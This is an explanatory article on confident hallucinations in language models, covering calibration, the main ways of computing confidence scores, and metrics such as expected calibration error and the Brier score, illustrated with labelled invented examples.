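# Confident hallucinations in language models and the gap between reported probability and factual correctness

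## What a confident hallucination is and what calibration means

A confident hallucination is a false or unsupported claim from a language model, with a high confidence score attached. The score, from 0 to 1, represents the probability that the claim is correct. People and software use these scores to decide which claims to accept, so they may accept a false claim that they would have rejected if its score were low. Calibration is the agreement between the scores and how often the claims are correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90 percent of claims with a score of 0.9 are correct.

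### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give the example of the name DEEPSEEK, which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. This is why *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

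None of these probabilities is the probability that a statement is true. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. After "tuna", "sandwich" and "salad" are both good predictions, and a phone keyboard that suggested them would be useful. But a program that made up whole sentences of this type would produce mostly false ones, because few of the possible combinations of person, dish, place and day ever occurred.

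Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model on a very large collection of text until it gives high probabilities to the words that actually follow. The resulting base model can only continue a text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of the model's answers to train it further. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, notes that models pick up errors and outdated information from the training text. Even without those flaws, a model predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts.

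### False claims and unsupported claims

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". They asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund traded in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said it did not know.

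"Confident" in "confident hallucination" refers to the wording, and a firmly worded answer can still have a low confidence score. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply gave only a date and expressed no doubt, yet the differences between them suggest that the model gave none of the dates a high probability. A score that reflected this disagreement would have been low, and a sensible system would have withheld the date. Researchers often call such unstable answers confabulations. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the term for answers that are arbitrary or incompatible from one attempt to the next.

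Other definitions are wider. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes "false or unsupported content" that a model presents as true. An unsupported claim has no backing in the source it should rest on, but it may still be true. If a summary of a company's annual report puts the workforce at 4,000 and the report gives no figure, the claim is unsupported even if the company does employ 4,000 people. Kalai and Vempala call a hallucination closed-domain when the claim lacks support in a particular document, such as this report, and open-domain when it has no basis in the training data.

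Some theoretical work defines hallucination without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala's mathematical framework treats any statement in the body of documents behind the training text as a fact. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. If the training text contains no errors, every false claim is also unsupported, and Kalai and colleagues use this assumption to make their results cover both. Real training text contains misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so a model can also repeat a falsehood that has plenty of support. Anyone who checks a model's claims must first decide whether "correct" means true or supported by the source, since the same confidence scores may be well calibrated under one definition but not the other.

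### Scores, thresholds and the weather forecaster

Hu and colleagues formally define a confidence score. For a question x and an answer a, let C(x, a) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The confidence score s(x, a) is an estimate of the probability that C(x, a) = 1. It applies to one particular answer, whereas they use "uncertainty" only for the spread of a model's probabilities over all possible answers to a question. The score may come from token probabilities, from a percentage the model writes out, or from the agreement among repeated answers.

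A system that acts on scores needs a threshold, t. It accepts claims with scores above t and abstains on the rest, for instance by displaying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. The share of claims it accepts is its coverage. The threshold makes the definition of a confident hallucination exact: a false or unsupported claim with a score above t. If t is 0.8, a false claim with a score of 0.85 is a confident hallucination. Raising t to 0.9 would make it a withheld error.

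Meteorologists had to ask whether probabilities like these deserve trust long before language models existed. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid considers a forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day. To check the forecasts, we take all the days given a probability of about 30 percent and count how many were wet. If the proportion over a long run is 30 percent, and the proportions also match the forecasts at every other probability, the forecaster is well calibrated. A calibration curve plots the observed proportions against the announced probabilities, and for a well-calibrated forecaster it is the diagonal.

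This check does not require anyone to know the "true" probability of rain on a given day, and Dawid doubts that such a quantity has a practical meaning. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, not of a single one. Rain after a forecast of 30 percent does not count against the forecaster, because it should rain on three in ten such days. One day can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. Likewise, a single false claim from a language model is not evidence of poor calibration, even if the claim had a score of 0.95.

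The calibration gap for a group of claims is their average confidence score minus the share of them that are correct. The gap is positive when the scores are too high on average (overconfidence) and negative when they are too low (underconfidence).

Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. In a town where three days in ten are wet, this forecaster always announces 30 percent and is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could tell from the forecasts when to carry an umbrella. The forecasts lack discrimination, the ability of scores to rank correct claims above incorrect ones. Forecasts can also discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated. This happens if a forecaster announces 60 percent before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry day, since it then rains every time the forecast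 is 60 percent and never when it is 40. If half the days are wet, the gaps of −0.4 and +0.4 cancel, so the average gap over all days is zero despite the poor calibration.

Kalai and colleagues list several calibration requirements for a forecaster, which vary in strictness. The loosest is that the average forecast match the overall frequency of rain. A stricter one is that the two match on days when the forecast exceeded some threshold t. Dawid's criterion requires a match at every forecast value. The threshold requirement matters most directly for a system that acts only on claims with a reported probability above t. Even a system that meets it exactly can be overconfident in some accepted claims and underconfident in others, because these errors can cancel in the average.

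### A worked example with 1,000 claims

Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims, and a system accepts those with a score above 0.9. It accepts 600, so coverage is 60 percent. The accepted claims have an average score of 0.95, and checkers find that 510 of them are correct.

| The 600 claims above 0.9 | With perfect calibration | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correct claims | 570 | 510 |
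| Errors | 30 | 90 |
| Share correct | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0.10 |

An average score of 0.95 implies that 5 percent of the 600 claims, or 30, are wrong. We would expect those errors even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. The 90 observed errors exceed that number by 60, which gives a calibration gap of 60/600, or 0.10.

Chance does not plausibly explain the surplus. If the scores were calibrated and the claims independent of one another, the number of errors would vary around 30 with a standard deviation of about 5, so a count outside the range from 20 to 40 would be unusual. A count of 35 could easily have occurred by chance. In a sample of only 20 claims, the expected number of errors would be one, and finding three would be only weak evidence of miscalibration.

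All 90 errors are confident hallucinations because each is a wrong answer with a score above the threshold. Inspecting an individual error can't show whether it belongs to the expected 30 or the surplus 60, since the split applies only to the total. A confident error may occur by chance in a calibrated system or result from miscalibration, but only miscalibration creates a gap between reported probability and factual correctness. A single false claim with a score of 0.97 is therefore a confident hallucination but very weak evidence about the system's calibration.

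The example also shows that calibration does little for accuracy. Dawid mentions the common suggestion that users adjust a poorly calibrated forecaster's numbers, reading 30 percent as 20 percent if it rains on only 20 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Here, that means subtracting 0.10 from each of the 600 scores, which lowers the average to 0.85 and closes the gap in the group. But the ranking of the claims, including the 90 errors, doesn't change. Since no original score can exceed 1, no corrected score can exceed 0.9, so the system would now withhold all 600 claims, including the 510 correct ones. To accept the correct claims and withhold the errors, it would need better discrimination or a model that makes fewer errors.

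### Two meanings of calibration

Papers on hallucination also use "calibration" for a property of the text that a model generates. Under Kalai and Vempala's definition, a model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with a probability of about z occur, on average, in a fraction z of naturally occurring text. This definition compares the model's output with a body of writing and does not cover how sure the model should be of a particular answer. Kalai and Vempala apply the test to pieces of information because calibration of single tokens means little. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are calibrated token by token but produce mostly gibberish.

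The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* refers to this calibration of text generation. It does not mean that trustworthy confidence scores make false claims unavoidable. Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday, and a model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates. The model is well calibrated as a text generator because, over many such people, each date is right about once in 365 times. If the program has to write a date, it will write a wrong one in 364 cases out of 365. The correct confidence score for whichever date it writes is also 1/365, or about 0.003. This is below any reasonable threshold, so a program that can withhold answers would withhold the date, and one that has to answer would hallucinate with low confidence.

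A system with well-calibrated confidence but badly calibrated text generation is just as easy to construct. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a calculator with a fixed database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it responds to everything else with "I don't know". Its output looks nothing like ordinary writing, so its text generation is badly calibrated. If it attaches a score of 1 to each answer and the answers are always right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated.

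Confusing the two kinds of calibration leads to serious misreadings. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated", where aligned models are those that post-training has made behave as intended. This is reasonable if it refers to text generation, because a model that abstains on unknown birthdays departs from the writing it learned from. It would be bad advice about confidence scores, because the calibration gap of 0.10 in the 1,000 claims compares scores with correct answers, and a developer has good reason to want that gap to be zero.

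The two meanings are close in multiple-choice tests, which may explain some of the confusion. When the reply is a single letter from A to D, the probability of the next token is also the probability of the answer. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 come from such a test and show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kalai and Vempala reprint the charts but caution that this is not the generative calibration they study.

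When a model answers in free text, the probability of a particular wording differs from the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. Each wording has its own probability, and the model's confidence in Paris is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing.

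## Where a model's confidence score comes from

A language model does not attach a confidence score to its answers by default, so a developer has to compute one. The five common methods are to use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model whether the answer is true, ask it for a confidence percentage, compare several of its answers to the same question, and train a small classifier on its internal activations. These methods can give very different scores to the same answer.

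This section uses the same example to explain each method. Someone asks a model when the lighthouse at Lindmoor, a fictional port, opened. The model replies "It opened in 1874", but the correct year is 1878.

### Token probabilities

A developer can record the probability of each token as the model writes. Suppose these are the values for the lighthouse answer:

| Token | It | opened | in | 187 | 4 |
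|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Multiplying them gives the probability of an answer s to a question x:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(s_N | s₁, …, s_(N−1), x)

Here the product is 0.24. Much of the reduction comes from "It", because the model could also have begun with "The lighthouse" or the year itself. That choice has nothing to do with when the lighthouse opened. The product for the two year tokens alone is 0.63.

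A language model splits its probability among paraphrases of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The paper measures the spread with entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94, and it would be the same if "It's Paris" were replaced with "Rome". Counting the two Paris answers as one meaning, with a probability of 0.9, lowers the entropy to 0.33.

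Length also distorts the score. Each additional token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long answers score lower than short ones even when they are no less accurate. Many developers therefore normalise for length by taking the geometric mean, P(s | x)^(1/N), which raises the lighthouse score from 0.24 to 0.75. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this has little theoretical justification, since it assumes that uncertainty does not depend on the length of the answer. Normalising also lets predictable words offset a doubtful one. If the model had written "It opened in the year 1874" and given the two extra words a probability of 0.99 each, the normalised score would have risen to 0.81, although the claim is the same.

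Even with a perfect correction for wording and length, adding up the probabilities of every way of saying 1874 gives the probability that the model will answer 1874, not the probability that 1874 is correct. If a popular guidebook had misprinted the date as 1874 and other texts had copied it, that sum could be 0.99 even though the date was wrong.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the model assess its own answer, aiming for a score that better reflects whether the claim is true. Their prompt repeats the question, gives the proposed answer and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to (A) as its next output. Paraphrases of the answer affect this score much less, because the model replies with a fixed label.

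Suppose that for the lighthouse answer, the model gives (A) a probability of 0.54 and (B) 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. P(True) is then 0.54. Some researchers divide this by the total for the two options, 0.90, which gives 0.60.

The results depended heavily on the prompt. Without solved examples, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 0.5. With 20 examples in the prompt, the largest model (52 billion parameters) was reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs.

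Self-evaluation is inherently difficult because a model tends to find its own answers plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from small models than from large ones. They suggest that a model's own answers may be close to the boundary between what it would accept and what it would reject.

### Contrastive factual evidence

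Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, reverse the order of the question. P(True) presents a claim and measures the probability of the word "true". Their method presents a statement about truth and measures the probability of the claim. They put the claim after the words "The following statement is factually true:" and compute its likelihood, q₁. Then they replace "true" with "false" and compute q₀. For a claim y with L tokens, the contrastive factual evidence is

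E(y) = [log q₁(y) − log q₀(y)] / L

They average this over five pairs of prompts. Bayes' rule then suggests how to turn the evidence into a confidence score:

confidence = σ(E(y) + α), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The term α is the logarithm of the ratio of true to false claims that one expects before seeing a particular claim. It is zero if one expects half of the claims to be true.

The subtraction should remove much of what makes token probabilities misleading. An unusual name such as Lindmoor lowers both likelihoods by about the same amount, so its effect cancels. Srey and colleagues prove a bound that depends on this cancellation. If α is correct and the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same mean, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, the root-mean-square calibration error is at most s√(1 − ρ)/(2√2), which falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. Whether the errors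 of real models are that strongly correlated has to be measured.

Suppose the lighthouse claim has ten tokens and a log-likelihood of −21 after "true" and −23 after "false". With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule converts the difference of 2 into a confidence of 0.88. Dividing the difference by ten tokens reduces it to 0.2 and the confidence to 0.55. Length normalisation therefore pulls the scores towards 0.5, which affects how to interpret the test results.

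The tests covered 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters and used 48,680 short statements in eight languages. The table gives AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ECE is the average absolute calibration gap over groups of claims with similar scores, so lower is better.

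| Score | AUROC, English | AUROC, Hindi | AUROC, all eight languages | ECE, all eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| P(True), divided by total for both options | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Contrastive factual evidence | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

Contrastive evidence has the lowest average ECE, but only because of Hindi and Thai. In the other six languages, the probability of the sentence has a lower ECE. The contrastive method also discriminates worst in Hindi and Thai, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.60, even though its ECE in those languages is about 0.06, compared with 0.16 in English. A score that is always close to 0.5 looks well calibrated when half the statements are true, like Dawid's forecaster who announces the same probability every day. Srey and colleagues attribute the low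 ECE in Hindi and Thai partly to this compression of scores toward 0.5. All the methods discriminate poorly in these two languages, so the weakness probably lies in what the models know or can express in them.

The method also requires a good estimate of the share of claims that are false, which developers rarely know for a new application. When Srey and colleagues varied that share between 10 and 90 percent but kept α at zero, ECE rose to as much as 0.4. Setting α correctly reduced it to as little as 0.04.

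They also tried to transfer the stronger English signal to Hindi. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model so that the evidence for each Hindi claim matched the evidence for its English translation, without labels marking the Hindi claims as true or false. AUROC in Hindi rose from 0.57 to 0.71, still well short of the model's 0.88 in English.

### Stated confidence

Asking the model for a number is the easiest method and works with any chatbot, including those that don't expose their token probabilities. Under a typical prompt, from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model must reply with an integer from 0 to 100, without any reasoning or explanation. The prompt defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderately confident and 100 as totally certain. A program extracts the number and divides it by 100. Suppose the model writes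 95 for the lighthouse.

The model produces its confidence score as it produces any other text, by predicting tokens, and the scores cluster at a few high round values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68.4 percent of cases. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B most often gave 95, and two Llama 4 models most often gave 90. The six models in that study used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. Their scores still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, but coarsely. Qwen3-235B, for example, gave 95 to about half of its answers, so a threshold on the score can't separate those answers from one another.

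Smaller models' confidence scores can fail to rank their answers even coarsely. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), six of seven models reported at least 95 percent confidence in more than 87 percent of trials. Two models never gave a low number in more than 500 trials. Replacing the numbers with ten verbal categories did not help and disrupted the models' answers to the questions.

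The confidence a model reports can depend as much on the form of the request as on the question. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that, when it should have been uncertain, wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of cases when it could answer in words, 27 percent when it could abstain and 80 percent when it had to give a number. Sometimes the reply contains no usable number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) treats this as a separate failure, because software has to find a valid number in the reply before anyone can check its calibration.

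### Agreement among samples

A model that is guessing often changes its answer when someone repeats the question, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this observation into a measure that ignores differences of wording. It builds on the 2023 work by Kuhn and colleagues and has three steps:

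1. The program asks the question M times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
2. It groups the answers by meaning. It compares each new answer with one answer from every existing group, and another language model judges whether each of the two implies the other in the context of the question. If both implications hold, the answer joins the group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
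3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy over the groups C₁, C₂ and so on:

SE(x) = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x)

A discrete version works without token probabilities by setting P(Cᵢ | x) to the share of samples in group i. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Suppose six of ten samples give 1874 as the year the lighthouse opened, three give 1878 and one gives 1884. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten samples gave the same year and 2.30 if each gave a different year.

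The semantic entropy of 0.90 describes the question, not any particular answer, so it would be the same if the system displayed the outlier, 1884. To get a confidence score for one answer, a developer can use the share of samples that agree with it, which is 0.6 for 1874 and 0.1 for 1884. Semantic entropy is more useful for deciding which questions to leave unanswered.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The models were of the Llama 2 generation, so the figures are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how well they would work today. Semantic entropy also takes more computation, because the system has to generate ten extra answers and compare them.

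The grouping can separate answers that are compatible. For a question about the launch of a British satellite television service, some samples gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. It can also miss an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found ten identical outputs for about 12 percent of the hallucinations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one dataset.

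### Probes

Inside the model, each token corresponds to a long list of numbers, its activations or hidden state, which every layer of the network updates. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether an answer is wrong, while the model itself stays unchanged. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) sets out the simplest version:

p = σ(w · u)

Here u is the hidden state at one layer and one position in the text, and w is a list of weights that researchers fit to answers labelled right or wrong. The output p is the probability of a hallucination, so the confidence score is 1 − p. If w · u is 0.62 for the lighthouse answer, p is 0.65 and the confidence score is 0.35. A developer can apply a probe before the model starts writing or after it has answered.

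Probes can score almost perfectly within a single dataset. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on the question-answering dataset HaluEval-QA, and between 0.90 and 0.93 on the harder TruthfulQA. But a probe can score this well by learning features that happen to separate right from wrong answers in one dataset. An earlier, related method had this problem. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on trivia alone, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a task that involved supplying the missing last word of a passage. Training on several tasks, including that one, raised the AUROC on the missing-word task to 0.85.

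*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) tries to remove the shortcuts by balancing the training data so that a probe cannot succeed using features of the answer alone. Small non-linear probes trained this way on trivia beat conventional ones in five of six tests on other datasets. They also beat linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on the original dataset, whereas the HaluEval-QA study found almost no difference between the two. One possible explanation is that a linear probe is enough to detect a shortcut but not correctness itself.

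It is also unclear how much probes add to what a developer can learn from the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined hidden states with output signals for two models. AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by no more than 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, where the output signals were already close to perfect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over simple features of the prompt. That paper gives a reason to expect only small gains. A model has to compute whether it will refuse to answer, so its activations must contain that information, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model does not have to represent whether its answer is correct.

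*Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes with output confidence in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. Output confidence was the better detector in every model above 410 million parameters. The probe's advantage was that it can flag a question before the model produces the first token of the answer.

### How the scores compare

With these invented numbers, the lighthouse answer has the following scores:

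| Method | Score for "It opened in 1874" | Accepted if t = 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, product | 0.24 | No |
| Token probabilities, normalised for length | 0.75 | Yes |
| P(True) | 0.54 | No |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | Yes |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.60 | No |
| Probe | 0.35 | No |

The answer is wrong in every row, but it counts as a confident hallucination only when confidence is measured by length-normalised token probability or stated confidence. A claim that a model has few confident hallucinations therefore means little unless it specifies which score was used.

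The largest comparison of stated confidence with internal signals found that the two often disagree. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 openly available models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, they asked each model for an answer and a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then compared the rating with the probability of the chosen option. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135. On two free-text tasks, they used semantic entropy as the internal signal, and the strength of the relationship again varied with the model and the task.

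When Zhang and colleagues averaged both scores over each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48. Most of that correlation came from the difference between base models and instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions and score higher on both measures. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation of the averages was practically zero. The stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was also less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for base models.

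One study describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If a model rates its confidence 9 or 10 both when its answer has a probability of 0.6 and when it has a probability of 0.99, readers can't tell the two cases apart from the rating. Adding praise, criticism or even irrelevant remarks to the start of the prompt raised the ratings and weakened their link with the internal probabilities. Instructing the model to report those probabilities made no significant difference.

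A low correlation between stated confidence and token probability does not show which is wrong, because token probabilities can be badly calibrated too. Stated confidence can also help to choose between answers even when it is a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and took a vote. Weighting the votes by stated confidence raised accuracy from 73 to 78 percent.

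### Whether confidence affects a model's own decision to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models themselves rely on something like confidence when they decide to abstain. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so they applied a correction fitted on 1,000 other questions. They then repeated the original questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

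GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions in the second round. Its corrected confidence from the first round predicted these decisions better than question difficulty, the availability of relevant documents, or topic and wording, with a standardised effect about ten times as large. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 percent, and each additional 10 points of confidence reduced the probability of abstaining by about 12 points. It correctly answered 69.1 percent of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question.

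To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it was answering. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding a scaled copy of this difference to the activations should raise confidence, and subtracting one should lower it. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 66.5 percent of the time with the largest subtraction and 7.0 percent with the largest addition, compared with 28.2 percent without any intervention.

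Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1 percent of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2 percent to changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The first figure probably overstates the role of confidence in the answers themselves. Their measure of the change in confidence includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains whenever that option has the highest probability, so the measure is very close to the outcome it is meant to explain. The intervention also came from a contrast between answering and abstaining, so it may have changed a general tendency to answer as well as confidence. The GPT-4o evidence does not have this weakness, because the confidence scores came from a round in which the model could not abstain, but it is only correlational.

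In a further test, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if confidence was below a given threshold. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o did not apply the numbers literally. When its confidence was 80 percent and the instructed threshold was 46 percent, it abstained about half the time. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will apply a threshold in a prompt as written.

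Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for token probabilities. This is surprising because stated confidence was a worse guide than token probabilities to whether an answer was correct. In Gemma, they trained linear probes on the activations just before the answer, and the probes predicted how confident the model would appear much better than whether it was right. The probes explained 58 percent of the variation in corrected token confidence and 39 percent of the variation in stated confidence, but they separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

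## How the gap between confidence and correctness is measured

Measuring calibration means comparing a model's confidence scores with graded answers. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Have the model answer them, and obtain a confidence score for each answer.
3. Grade each answer as correct or incorrect. A long answer first has to be split into separate claims.
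4. Sort the answers into groups with similar scores, called bins.
5. In each bin, compare the average score with the share of correct answers.

The choice of questions, grader and bins can change the result considerably, even if the model and its scores stay the same.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. It is a binned version of Dawid's calibration curve. Bins below the diagonal are overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, drew such diagrams for two image classifiers. The results for a five-layer network lay close to the diagonal. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a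 large gap may involve only a handful of them. A histogram of the scores shows these counts.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin m contains nₘ of the n claims, with an average score of confₘ and a share correct of accₘ, then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

The absolute value prevents a positive gap in one bin from cancelling a negative gap in another.

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the system accepted the 600 with scores above 0.9. Suppose another 250 score between 0.7 and 0.9, and the remaining 150 score lower.

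| Scores | Claims | Average score | Correct claims | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 600 | 0.95 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 250 | 0.80 | 180 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02 |
| Below 0.7 | 150 | 0.50 | 75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 × 0 = 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.845 | 765 | 0.765 | 0.08 | ECE = 0.08 |

For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.10.

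A model that gave every claim a score of 0.765 would have an ECE of 0, because all the claims would be in one bin and 76.5 percent of them would be correct. But like those of Dawid's forecaster who announces the same probability every day, its scores would not discriminate between correct and incorrect claims, so a threshold would accept either all the claims, including the 235 errors, or none. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can also produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. If a model is right 96 percent of the time and always reports 0.99, its ECE is 0.03.

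### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the score of claim i, and cᵢ is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. A lower result is better. At a score of 0.95, a wrong claim adds 0.9025 to the sum and a correct claim adds 0.0025.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected result. If a claim has a probability q of being correct and the model reports s, the expected penalty is

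q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

If the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability s and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), the expected penalty is smallest when s equals q, the model's chance of being right. With the absolute difference instead, the expected penalty would be q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s, and a model with a 70 percent chance of being right would minimize it by reporting 100 percent.

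If all claims in a bin have the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- **Reliability** is Σₘ (nₘ/n)(confₘ − accₘ)², the average squared calibration gap. Despite the name, lower is better. In the example it is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.08², or 0.0076.
- **Resolution** is Σₘ (nₘ/n)(accₘ − acc)², where acc is the overall share correct. It is high when some bins contain mostly correct claims and others mostly errors. In the example it is 0.0154.
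- **Uncertainty** is acc(1 − acc), or 0.1798. It depends only on the share of correct claims, so no change to the scores affects it.

The Brier score is therefore 0.172. The constant score of 0.765 has a reliability and a resolution of 0, so its Brier score is 0.180. The constant score has the better ECE, but the original scores have the better Brier score because they partly separate correct claims from errors.

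The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models with different accuracy. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and always reports 0.95 has a Brier score of 0.048, far better than 0.172, even though its reported probabilities do not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

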